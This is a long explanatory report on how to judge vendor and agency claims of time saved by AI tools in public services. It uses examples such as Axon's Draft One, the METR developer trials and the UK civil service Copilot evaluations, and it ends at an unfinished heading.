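# How reliable are vendor-reported efficiency claims for AI tools in the public sector

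## What an efficiency claim says and who makes it

Police forces, hospitals, courts and government departments use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to draft reports, clinical notes and letters. In a 2024 pilot survey of UK public sector organisations, 42% had tested, used or planned to use AI, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025). The case for buying an AI tool usually rests on the staff time it saves. An efficiency claim is a statement that a tool reduces the time or cost of doing some work.

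When Axon, the American maker of the Taser stun gun, launched its AI police report writer, Draft One, it quoted a customer as saying that time spent writing reports had fallen by 82% (Axon, 2024). *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) found no significant time saving in a 2024 randomised trial of Draft One at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire. The tool was then running on OpenAI's GPT-4.

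The 82% figure is a vendor claim, meaning an efficiency claim published by the company selling the tool. This includes customer quotations that the company chooses to print. Axon chose to quote a police sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, and was unlikely to put a disappointed customer in a press release. A high number helps a vendor sell the tool and sometimes its other products. Axon has spent years adding body cameras, an evidence platform and virtual reality training to the Taser, and these bring in recurring revenue, according to Covering Companies' *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025). Draft One, the report-writing tool, works for customers of Axon's cameras and evidence platform, so a persuasive figure for it also gives them a reason to keep using those products.

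An agency claim comes from the public body that uses or promotes the tool. Its staff earn no commission, but they still benefit from a high figure. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's evaluation handbook, says departments need evidence of effectiveness for spending reviews and for challenges from auditors or parliamentary committees. A high figure also makes the decision to buy the tool look sound. Agencies do sometimes publish poor results. The digital-rights group EFF reported that police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. Their deputy chief said that the time officers spent reviewing drafts had cut into the saving. Poor results probably deserve more trust than good ones, although it is easier for an agency to admit that a trial failed than that a five-year contract did.

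An independent evaluation is a study whose authors neither sell the tool nor answer for the decision to buy it. The Manchester trial qualifies, though not perfectly, because Barter works for the department that tested the tool. Independent authors have their own interests too. A striking result, high or low, gets more attention than a dull one, and the industry sometimes influences what they study. Parker (2026), of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues in *Measuring up* that AI companies shape much of the research on productivity and how its results reach the public, and that positive figures get the headlines.

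The source of a figure is a reason to check it, but doesn't settle whether it is right. A vendor that compared its users' task times with those of similar workers without the tool would have better evidence than a professor who asked the users how much faster they felt.

### From a saved minute to national productivity

Efficiency claims tend to start as minutes saved on one task and end up in speeches as claims about money or growth. The steps are minutes saved on a task, net minutes saved by a worker, more or better service, money, and national productivity, and a figure can be true at one step but false at the next.

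In a hypothetical council office, caseworkers answer tenants' complaints using an AI tool that writes a first draft and cuts drafting time by 20 minutes a letter. This is the gross saving, the time the tool removes from producing a draft or answer. But the caseworkers now have to check each draft against the file, correct it, and sometimes discard it and start again, which takes an average of 17 minutes a letter. The net saving is the gross saving minus the time spent checking, correcting, discarding outputs and doing extra work the tool created, which here leaves three minutes. The claim "saves 20 minutes a letter" would be accurate for drafting but would greatly overstate how much time the caseworkers save overall.

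At 20 letters a week, saving three minutes a letter gives each caseworker an hour and the office eight hours. Axon does the same kind of sum on its product card for Draft One, where it says that if eight officers each save an hour per shift, the agency gains "the equivalent of an extra eight-hour shift in the field". The arithmetic is correct, but the time comes in small amounts spread over eight people's days, and somebody has to reorganise the work before it adds up to a shift that a manager could put on a rota. Some of the time will go into more or better letters, and some will go to no particular use.

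Even when managers capture the saved time, the service may not improve. Parker reports that in the Ada Lovelace Institute's research on AI transcription in social work, social workers hoped to spend the saved time on their relationships with clients, while some managers implied that they might raise caseloads instead. Higher caseloads could still be a productivity gain, but they could become a loss if the strain drives people out of the profession or leaves less time for safe practice.

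A cashable saving lets an organisation cut its budget, rather than just freeing time that staff use for something else. The eight hours saved each week in the invented office equal roughly a fifth of a full-time post, but they are spread across eight people, so the council's wage bill stays the same unless someone leaves or works fewer hours. The council pays the licence fee either way. Productivity studies rarely count the technology's lifetime cost, according to Parker, so a saving that looks cashable may be smaller than the cost of achieving it.

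Economists who want to apply such results to the whole economy usually restate them as uplift, the percentage rise in output per hour credited to a tool. If a tool removes a fraction *s* of the time a task takes, output per hour on that task rises by *s* / (1 − *s*). A 6% cut in time gives an uplift of a little over 6%, while an 82% cut would mean more than five times the output per hour. The uplift applies only to the task. If letters fill half of a 34-hour week, a caseworker who saves an hour on them has freed about 3% of the job. Multiplying the 20 minutes by the number of public employees gives a very large number that no longer reflects the work of the office it came from.

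The UK government has estimated possible savings and productivity benefits of up to £45 billion a year, but the UK Statistics Authority noted in a March 2025 review that there was no unified view on whether large productivity gains from AI were feasible or what they would cost to deliver.

### How to find out whether a tool saved time

The council office manager could calculate three quite different figures for the same tool. Suppose a letter used to take 60 minutes, and four of the eight caseworkers now have the tool.

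The quickest method is to ask the four caseworkers. They remember a draft appearing in seconds instead of a blank page, and they estimate that they save 20 minutes per letter, a third of the old time. This is a self-reported saving, because the users estimate it themselves. The manager could instead look up when each caseworker opened and finished each letter. That would give a measured saving, which is based on system logs, timestamps or an observer. Here the average in the logs is 48 minutes per letter, 12 minutes (20%) less than before.

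But suppose the council also shortened its standard letter that month, so everyone sped up, with or without AI. To isolate the tool's effect, the manager needs a comparison group of similar workers without the tool, to show what would have happened anyway. The other four caseworkers went from 60 minutes to 51. So 9 of the 12 minutes had nothing to do with the tool, which saved only three minutes, or about 6%. All three figures, 33%, 20% and 6%, describe one office in one month, and a vendor could report any of them in a press release as "time saved".

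If the four volunteered to use the tool, they may be the keenest people in the office or the ones furthest behind. A randomised trial decides by chance who gets the tool, so that the groups differ only in having it. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends that officials consider this design first, and notes that it suits AI tools well because evaluators can control exactly who has access to a digital product and when. A department can still give everyone the tool by drawing lots for who gets it in the spring and who waits until autumn. If the rollout has already happened, evaluators can compare how the two groups changed over time, as in the subtraction above, 12 minus 9. This method, called difference-in-differences, is reliable only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

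Assigning people at random makes the groups alike on average, but groups of four can still differ a lot by chance. Suppose four caseworkers with the tool took 38, 44, 50 and 60 minutes, and four without it took 35, 45, 55 and 69. The averages are 48 and 51, but the slowest person in the second group took almost twice as long as the quickest. If that slowest caseworker had swapped places with the quickest one in the tool group, the tool group would have had the higher average. Researchers call a difference significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so large. "No significant saving" therefore means that any saving in the study could not be distinguished from chance variation. A trial with few people or very uneven tasks can miss a real saving.

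The UK government guidance also asks evaluators to describe what the comparison group was doing. This affects the measured gain. A drafting tool will look better against caseworkers who start from a blank page than against those who already have good templates, so a buyer whose staff have templates should expect the smaller gain.

The gap between reported and measured time matters for real claims too. Ian Adams, lead author of the Manchester trial and a former police officer, expected AI to save time but suspected that Axon's 82% figure was "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. Honest users can still be wrong, for instance if they mistake less effort for less time. Survey design can widen the gap, as in the productivity studies Parker describes, which ask people to estimate the time AI saved them without letting them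 answer that a task took longer. For the National Statistician's review, public sector workers in Great Britain recorded their activities over 24 hours in an online diary in February 2024. A diary is still a self-report, but it relies much less on memory.

### How statisticians measure public sector output

National productivity, the last link in the chain, is hard to measure for public services. Productivity is output divided by inputs. A firm can value its output at what customers paid, but murder investigations and state school places have no market price. According to the economist Stephen Aldridge, most countries therefore measure public output by public inputs, though the UK is an exception.

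The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency, compiles an index of output and divides it by an index of inputs: staff, goods and services, and the wearing out of buildings and equipment. An AI subscription would count among the goods and services. On the output side, the ONS counts what a service does, such as hospital treatments or legal aid cases, and weights each activity by its cost. In simplified form:

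growth in output = sum over activities of (share of cost × this year's count ÷ last year's count)

The index weights each activity by its cost, so one more heart operation changes it more than one more blood test. Cost stands in for value because nobody has a good estimate of what each activity is worth to society.

A hospital could raise a simple count of its output by rushing patients through, so the Office for National Statistics (ONS) adjusts the count for quality in several services. In healthcare, the adjustment includes survival after an operation, waiting times and patients' experience. In the criminal courts, it includes how long cases take to finish. The ONS estimates that output for public order and safety, which covers courts, prisons, probation and fire services, rose by 2.9% in 2023 before adjustment. After adjustment, it fell by 4.7%, partly because court cases were taking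 longer and reoffending had worsened. An AI tool that sped up criminal cases could therefore raise measured output even if the courts heard no more of them.

The ONS has no usable count for the remaining services, so it assumes that their output equals their inputs. These services make up roughly a third of the total and include defence, immigration and a broad group of other government services. Their productivity growth is zero by definition. If an immigration office used AI to decide more cases with the same staff, the statistics would show no productivity gain. Buying the software would even raise measured output, because the ONS counts extra inputs as extra output.

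The ONS measures some police output directly and assumes the rest equals inputs. In March 2026 it published productivity growth for the police for the first time, with 55.1% of output directly measured in 2023. The direct part covers crime investigation, missing persons and road collisions involving death or serious injury. For crime, the ONS counts cases as they close, giving a high weight to a charge and a low weight to a case closed without a suspect. The figures are not yet adjusted for quality. Patrol is in the part where output is assumed to equal inputs, so if a British force used an AI report writer to move officers from paperwork to patrol, as vendors promise, its measured productivity would stay the same unless it also closed more cases.

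None of these statistics shows whether a purchase was wise. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) warns that they do not measure value for money or show whether a service bought its inputs at the lowest possible cost. They are also too coarse to isolate the effect of one tool. The ONS bulletin of November 2026 estimates that total public service productivity grew by 0.5% in 2025, leaving it 2.9% below its 2019 level. The 95% interval around the 2025 growth figure runs from −1.9% to 2.9%, based on how far the quarterly and annual methods have differed in the past. These provisional figures also leave out changes in quality after 2023, so they miss any improvement AI has since made to the quality of a service. The accredited annual series, *Public service productivity* (ONS, 2026), came out on 30 March 2026 and stops at 2023. On that timetable, the figure for 2026 is due in about March 2029.

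## Finding out how a headline figure was measured

National statistics are too coarse to show whether one tool worked, so anyone judging an efficiency claim has to find the measurement behind it. That usually means going from the speech or news story to the press release, then to the study, and then past the study's summary to the paragraph that explains who recorded the time and how. Copying out the exact wording at each step is useful, because people shorten claims as they repeat them. They turn "up to 30 minutes" into "30 minutes", for example, and drop "users estimate". If there is no study behind the press release, the figure is no better as evidence than a customer quotation.

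Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, found posts that had changed a figure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The posts credited METR with finding an 18% productivity boost among programmers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), the source of the figure, estimated that ten programmers finished tasks in 18% less time when they could use AI. The data were compatible with anything from 38% less time to 9% more. Among 47 other programmers the estimated cut was only 4%, and METR called the whole experiment an unreliable signal. The posts also treated the cut in time as an equal rise in productivity, but an 18% cut in time is a 22% rise in output per hour.

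### Which evidence to trust more

The trail will usually end at one of five kinds of evidence. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Evidence | Where the number comes from | Errors it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Customer quotation | One customer's impression, which the vendor chose to print | The vendor can pick its happiest customer, and nobody can check the sum |
| User survey | Users' own estimates of the time they saved | People misjudge their savings, and keen users are likelier to reply |
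| Before-and-after pilot | The same staff's times before and after they got the tool | The tool gets the credit for anything else that changed |
| Comparison with non-users | Times of staff with and without the tool over the same period | The users may have differed from the non-users from the start |
| Randomised trial with logged time | System records for two groups that differ only by chance | A small trial can miss a real effect, staff may refuse to work without the tool, and the result may not carry over to other work |

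These kinds of evidence differ in how they estimate the time the work would have taken without the tool, which nobody can log. Customers and survey respondents guess it. Evaluators running a before-and-after pilot use the time the work took before the tool was introduced, and those running a comparison or a randomised trial use the time taken by colleagues without the tool.

Good logs do not fill this gap. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from seven of its technical staff. It had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Dividing that estimate by the time people actually spent gave savings factors of about 1.5 to 13. Only the time spent came from records, so the result belongs near the bottom of the table.

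A large sample does not make self-reported time savings accurate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 companies and said its products saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day. A survey that large has little random error, but if most people misjudge their savings in the same direction, the average will still be wrong. The same problem could affect the 26 minutes a day that the UK government reported for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which civil servants had estimated themselves.

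The order of the table is a rule of thumb, and a large comparison can be better evidence than a randomised trial of eight caseworkers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that took up AI coding tools at different dates, and used the differences in timing to estimate the tools' effects. This method accounts for lasting differences between early and late adopters, but if a firm bought the tool and reorganised its teams in the same month, it would not separate the two effects.

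### How badly people judge their own savings

Self-reported savings would be less of a problem if the errors cancelled out, but the experiments so far suggest that they favour the tool.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 participants in the United States, using small tasks such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. They registered their plans in advance. To study time savings, they asked 600 people to predict how long such tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot. Another 1,001 people then did the tasks, randomly assigned to work with or without the chatbot, while a hidden timer ran. People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5 seconds, too little to distinguish from chance.

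Nearly all of the error was in the forecasts for AI. People predicted they would need 99 seconds working alone and took 93.7 on average. With the chatbot, they predicted 43.3 seconds and took 86.2. They had apparently forgotten to allow for writing the prompt (48.7 seconds on average) and reading the answer (37.6 seconds). On the easier versions of the tasks, people with the chatbot were ten seconds slower than people without it.

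Using the chatbot did not correct the mistake. In another of the experiments, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. The AI group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Staff surveyed at the end of a pilot are in a similar position, although a pilot lasts for months and Yu and colleagues studied only minutes of use.

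One likely reason people overestimate AI's speed is that the work feels easier. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), an experiment with 1,237 people, participants reported less effort with AI even though they took just as long. They overestimated the speed of AI, but not when they imagined help from another person. The design is so close to that of Yu and colleagues' study that it's safer not to count it as independent confirmation. Less effort is a benefit an employer might reasonably pay for, but it does not free any hours.

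The gap between 55.7 and 7.5 seconds is not a reliable guide to office work. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and every task took under five minutes, so typing a prompt used up much of the time the tool could have saved. The participants were also forecasting, whereas staff surveys ask people to look back.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested longer work for METR and asked for estimates before and after. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a virtual coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tools dated from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

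Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%. Police officers have also felt faster with AI when they were not.

The times in METR's trial came from the programmers' own notes on each task, although the researchers also had screen recordings and labelled 143 hours of them. People whose notes showed a slowdown still believed that AI had sped them up. It is much easier to report how long a job took than how long it would have taken otherwise. A council that can't afford system logs could therefore ask staff with and without the tool how long their last five letters took, and calculate the difference.

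The trial studied experts working on code they knew very well, in projects with strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not apply to other work or to later models.

The estimated cuts of 18% and 4% come from a follow-up that METR started in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial. They reversed the direction of the original result, but the experiment had also become less reliable. According to METR (2026), a growing share of programmers would not take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done that way. Those who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50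 an hour, which probably put some people off.

Most of this pushes the estimate down, because the missing people and tasks are probably those that AI helps most. METR thinks it likely that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis by an outside blogger, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The larger gain on those tasks fits METR's explanation, though even 12% is well below the speed-up that programmers had attributed to much weaker tools in 2025.

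The breakdown is a reason for a public body to run the trial early. Once staff have used a tool for a year, few will volunteer to give it up, and the volunteers will not be typical. Frontier Economics' *Assessing the returns from investing in AI* recommends controlled trials before full rollout, so that the results can still inform the business case.

### Questions to ask about a figure

A buyer can put these questions to whoever is quoting the number:

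- **Who paid for the study, and who wrote it up?** If the vendor did both, ask whether anyone outside the company has seen the data, and whether it would have published a poor result.
- **Who chose the users?** Volunteers and hand-picked sites tend to flatter a tool. A list of everyone who had access, including people who stopped using it, is more useful than a list of active users.
- **How many people answered, out of how many?** In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) had 349 usable responses, but only about 2% of the people it emailed had replied.
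- **Could a user report losing time?** Suppose five caseworkers each save ten minutes and five each lose ten. The true average is zero. If the form offers nothing lower than "no time saved", the survey will show an average saving of five minutes.
- **What is the unit?** Minutes of drafting, minutes to a finished letter and minutes per working day are all different, and so are speed and quality.
- **Which version did they test, and when?** A product can keep its name while the vendor replaces the AI model underneath, so ask for the model as well.

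The unit of measurement can change the headline figure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave 500 people recruited online one of four workplace tasks and randomly chose who could use a leading language model from early 2025. In AISI's *AI and the future of work*, the people with AI scored 25% higher on quality and earned 61% more points per minute, but the difference in time between the groups was not significant. A press office could truthfully print "25% better", "61% more productive" or "no significant time saving". The 61% probably includes a drop in time that the trial was too small to confirm, and it also assumes that every extra minute adds the same amount of quality. Results also varied by task. On one that involved interpreting information for others, AI cut the time by 42% without improving quality. On a planning task, it made no significant difference on any measure.

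In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but said the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's explanation is that AI makes some work so quick that people do things they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that the project barely needs. Similarly, a policy team that writes ten briefings where it used to write two could claim to have saved the time the extra eight would have taken without AI, even if nobody wanted them.

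Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest figures of any group. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's list of weaknesses

The Ada Lovelace Institute's May 2026 briefing, *Measuring up: Evaluating claims about AI and productivity in the UK public sector*, by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies, describes many of these problems. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, sets out its list of recurring weaknesses, which covers flawed methods as well as the industry influence, selective headlines and missing lifetime costs that Parker described. Most studies measure time or cost and leave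 out service quality, fairness and staff wellbeing. Many estimates of savings ignore what else the money could have bought. Few researchers follow the use of AI over time, and workers and the public rarely help to design the studies.

In one flawed method that doesn't use surveys, some researchers take a database that splits jobs into tasks and have an AI model judge which of those tasks AI could do. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* describes the Institute's concern that this is circular, because AI systems are judging their own capabilities. METR's analysis of transcripts has a similar weakness, though it began with work that people had done. An estimate from a task database may involve no worker and no tool, so it is weaker evidence of time saved than even a user survey. It can still help a department decide what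 to test.

The Institute also warns that some civil service tools now automate this kind of estimate, which would spread the same error across many business cases.

Deshmukh and Davies want researchers to report ranges, combine several methods and track error rates and user satisfaction alongside time. As Parker explains, they did not aim to criticise particular studies, so their recommendations cannot be used to establish whether any one figure is wrong. Following them all would also be a lot to ask of a small council. If it can collect only two measures, the most useful would probably be the time to a finished piece of work and the number of errors found later, because together they show whether staff have gained speed by checking less.

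### Whether trials of older tools still count

A vendor can reasonably answer a disappointing trial result by saying that the trial used an old version. The Manchester police trial used GPT-4 in 2024, and the programmers who slowed down were using models from early 2025. The models on sale in late 2026 are far stronger.

The reply also casts some doubt on the case against surveys. Surveys tend to show larger gains than experiments do, and METR points out that this may be partly because the tools improved, not only because people exaggerate. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later. METR knew of only one study that had collected both kinds of evidence from the same people on the same measure, its own trial of 16 programmers.

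The best support for the vendors' reply is a pilot that METR published on 30 November 2026. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had AI, nobody had a reason to refuse to take part. The pilot shows that a change of model can make a large difference, but not how either group would have compared with people working without AI.

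The task was also unusually easy to check. A participant can find out whether a script runs faster by running and timing it, while a caseworker checking a letter for accuracy has to read it against the file.

In the council office described earlier, 17 minutes of checking and correcting left a net saving of only three minutes a letter. Suppose caseworkers spend ten of those 17 minutes reading the draft against the file and seven repairing or discarding bad drafts. A newer model that made no mistakes would remove the seven minutes and raise the net saving to ten, so the old trial would understate the current tool's saving by more than two thirds. The other ten minutes would remain for as long as a caseworker has to vouch for the letter. The office could check only a sample of letters, which might be sensible if errors became rare enough, but it would save that time by accepting a risk of missed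 errors.

Software firms have already run into this limit with newer tools. Chen and Stratton found that AI agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but that the gains did not fully reach the firms' output. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revising. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes another study in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Checking may well limit savings more in public services than in software, because programmers can run automatic tests on their code and there is no equivalent for a housing letter or a witness statement.

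The vendors' reply is therefore strongest where staff in the old trial lost time to poor drafts, and weakest where they lost it to reading, verifying or waiting for someone else's approval. A buyer can tell which applies only if the trial logged the time lost to each cause separately.

A vendor could supply the missing evidence by repeating the trial with the current version on the same kind of work, timing each document until someone signs it off. If staff will no longer work without the tool, the vendor could follow METR's example and randomly assign the old and new versions. It may also be able to find out with less work from its own records, since many products can log how much of each draft staff rewrite and how long they take to approve it. If staff rewrite less with each release but take just as long to approve drafts, checking now limits the time saved, and a better model won't help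 much.

Without something of this kind, a vendor can excuse any bad trial result by pointing to a newer version, because there will always be one. The 82% that Axon quoted for Draft One also dates from 2024, so if the Manchester trial is too old to count, so is that figure.

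## Microsoft 365 Copilot in the UK civil service: one product, three evaluations

The UK government reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot saved users 26 minutes a day. This is a good figure to trace because most of the working behind it is public and two departments studied the same product in other ways. Copilot is Microsoft's paid AI assistant, built into Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. It drafts and summarises text, takes meeting notes and searches the user's files and emails.

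The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot across 12 government organisations in late 2024 and published the results in June 2025. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) reported on its own users in August 2025, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did so in January 2026. Both departments had taken part in the GDS trial, so the three evaluations partly cover the same people. In each case, the body that handed out the licences also ran the evaluation, so all three results are agency claims.

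### Where the 26 minutes came from

According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 government employees had a Copilot licence between 30 September and 31 December 2024. Towards the end, GDS surveyed them, and 7,115 people answered. Respondents estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" up to "more than an hour".

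GDS converted each range to its midpoint, so a range of 15 to 30 minutes, for example, would count as 22.5 minutes. The top range has no midpoint, so GDS set it at 60 minutes. The average of all the answers was 26 minutes.

That arithmetic is reasonable, and counting the top range as 60 minutes is cautious, since everyone who chose it claimed to save more. The problem is that the figures rely on people's own estimates, and people tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them.

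The survey also had no option for reporting lost time, though this probably matters less than it sounds. Even if all of the 17% of respondents who noticed no clear saving had lost ten minutes a day, the average would fall by only about two minutes.

GDS then estimated that people who saved 26 minutes every working day would each gain 13 days a year. It did not publish its calculation, but 26 minutes a day over 230 working days of seven and a half hours comes to 13.3 days. Nobody had used the tool for a year. GDS thought savings might grow as people got better at using it, but use in Word and Outlook had fallen by the end of the trial. Christmas may explain some of that fall.

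The bigger problem is the 12,885 licence holders who did not answer. If none of them saved any time, the average for everyone would be:

26 × 7,115 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 9 minutes a day

That comes to a little under five days a year. This lower bound accounts only for non-response and still assumes the 7,115 respondents' answers are accurate.

The nine-minute estimate is probably too pessimistic about people who did not answer the survey. Microsoft's usage records showed about 80% of licence holders as active, meaning they had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days. Only 2% of survey respondents had never used it, so the survey seems to have reached the keener users. If the inactive 20% saved nothing and all the active users saved as much as the respondents, the average would be about 21 minutes. Even that is generous, because a single prompt in a month counted as active use.

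GDS described the savings as broadly consistent across professions, but Microsoft's chart of the results shows project delivery staff reporting savings of more than 35 minutes a day and tax staff 11. A manager who used 26 minutes in a business case for tax staff would be claiming more than twice what those staff reported.

GDS could not establish what people did with the time they saved. Among users, 82% would not want to go back to working without Copilot, but only 63% thought their productivity would decline if they lost it, so some apparently valued it for reasons other than output. Several users with dyslexia or dyspraxia said Copilot made writing much easier, a benefit that a figure in minutes doesn't capture.

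### The Department for Business and Trade's diaries

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) used a diary instead of a question about an average day. The department had 1,000 licences for October to December 2024 and gave about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff. For one week in November, it asked licence holders to record each task they used Copilot for, how many hours it took, and how many hours they would have expected it to take without Copilot. The department received 300 usable diaries covering 1,424 tasks, a response rate of 32%. Volunteers filled in 82% of the diaries.

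The second of those numbers is still a guess, but it is about one task the person has just done, which is easier than summing up a typical day over several weeks. The diary also had two questions that GDS had not asked: whether the person used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence.

DBT used the answers to correct the savings. Suppose an official thinks a briefing would take two hours by hand, and she finishes it in half an hour with Copilot. The raw saving is 1.5 hours. If she then throws the briefing away, DBT replaces the saving with the time she spent, counted as a loss (−0.5 hours), because she got nothing for it. DBT makes the same change if she used the briefing but would never have written it without Copilot, because the tool added half an hour to her week.

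The corrections changed some tasks much more than others. All the savings in the table are average hours per task.

| Task | Times recorded | Raw saving | After correcting for unused outputs | After correcting for new tasks too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 233 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
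| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The time saving for drafting hardly changes after adjustment, because people mostly kept the drafts and had to write those documents anyway. Image generation had one of the larger raw savings, at 1.5 hours per image. It becomes a loss after adjustment, because people discarded many of the images and would not have made others without the tool.

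DBT published no daily total, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Multiplying the average time saved on each task by the number of times people recorded it, then dividing by 300 people and five days, gives about 56 minutes per person per day. Excluding unused outputs reduces this to about 47 minutes, and also excluding new tasks reduces it to about 24. Together, these corrections remove more than half of the time that users believed they had saved. The estimate leaves out people checking their own writing, because DBT published only the final average for that task. DBT warned against comparing its results with those of other departments, so the similarity to GDS's 26 minutes may well be a coincidence.

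If the licence holders who returned no diary saved nothing, the 24 minutes become about eight, much like GDS's nine.

#### Is it fair to count new work as lost time?

The correction for new tasks accounts for about 23 minutes of the 32-minute drop, so the lower figure depends heavily on whether that correction is fair.

The correction is right for measuring how much time Copilot saved on staff's existing work, because the official's new briefing took half an hour and did not shorten any of her other work.

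DBT's correction is too harsh as a measure of whether Copilot was useful, though, because it values any new work at zero. The briefing was presumably worth less than two hours of her time, or she would have written it by hand. But she presumably thought it was worth at least the half hour she spent on it. If she judged correctly, the net benefit was between zero and 1.5 hours. The raw figure is at the top of that range, and DBT's correction is below it.

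People don't always judge well when to use a new tool, and some of the images were probably made out of curiosity. Counting those as a small loss of time seems about right. Other new work was obviously useful. One user with a hearing disability told interviewers that Copilot's record of a meeting let them catch up quickly and contribute, instead of staying quiet for fear of having missed something. Counting new tasks as zero minutes would be a sensible middle course, but DBT's published averages don't let anyone outside the department redo the calculation that way. If these 300 people's own estimates were right, a fair figure for their daily saving is probably between 24 and 47 minutes.

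The correction for unused outputs has a smaller flaw. In the diary, DBT asked participants how long the task took to complete. Someone who spent 10 minutes on a useless Copilot draft and then 30 minutes writing by hand could reasonably have entered 40 minutes. DBT would then have recorded a loss of 40 minutes when the real loss was 10.

#### The timed tasks

DBT's researchers knew that enthusiasts might exaggerate, so they also watched people work. They set short fictional tasks for 11 people, six with Copilot and five without, and timed them from recordings. Another analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

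| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Summarising two reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |

These savings were measured, but every average in the table comes from two or three people. The 29 minutes saved on summaries, for instance, is the difference between the average times of three people and two others, so one slow reader could account for much of it. DBT reasonably said the results should only supplement the diaries.

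It had less support for its conclusion that the timed tasks showed similar trends to the diaries and that bias had therefore made little difference. The two sources agree on summaries but not on Excel or slides. In the diaries, people reported saving two hours per Excel analysis, or 0.6 hours after the corrections, but the timed users took longer with Copilot and made more mistakes. The diaries showed no saving on slides, while the timed users were nearly eight minutes faster. However, their slides were so inaccurate that somebody would have had to redo them, so the net saving might well have been negative.

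Even the email results are hard to reconcile. In the diaries, people recorded saving 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, per email, but people without Copilot wrote the whole test email in under eight minutes. The test email may have been shorter than most, but if ordinary emails take about as long, nobody can save 12 minutes on one.

Microsoft's usage records offer another check on GDS's estimate that Copilot saves 26 minutes a day. Licence holders at DBT averaged 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day, and about 30% of them used it on a typical working day. If users across government behaved the same way, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to reach GDS's figure. Copilot could save that much by minuting a long meeting, but that seems very unlikely for most emails and quick questions. The check is crude because DBT did not explain what counts as an action and made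 no allowance for leave or part-time work.

#### What "no evidence" of productivity meant

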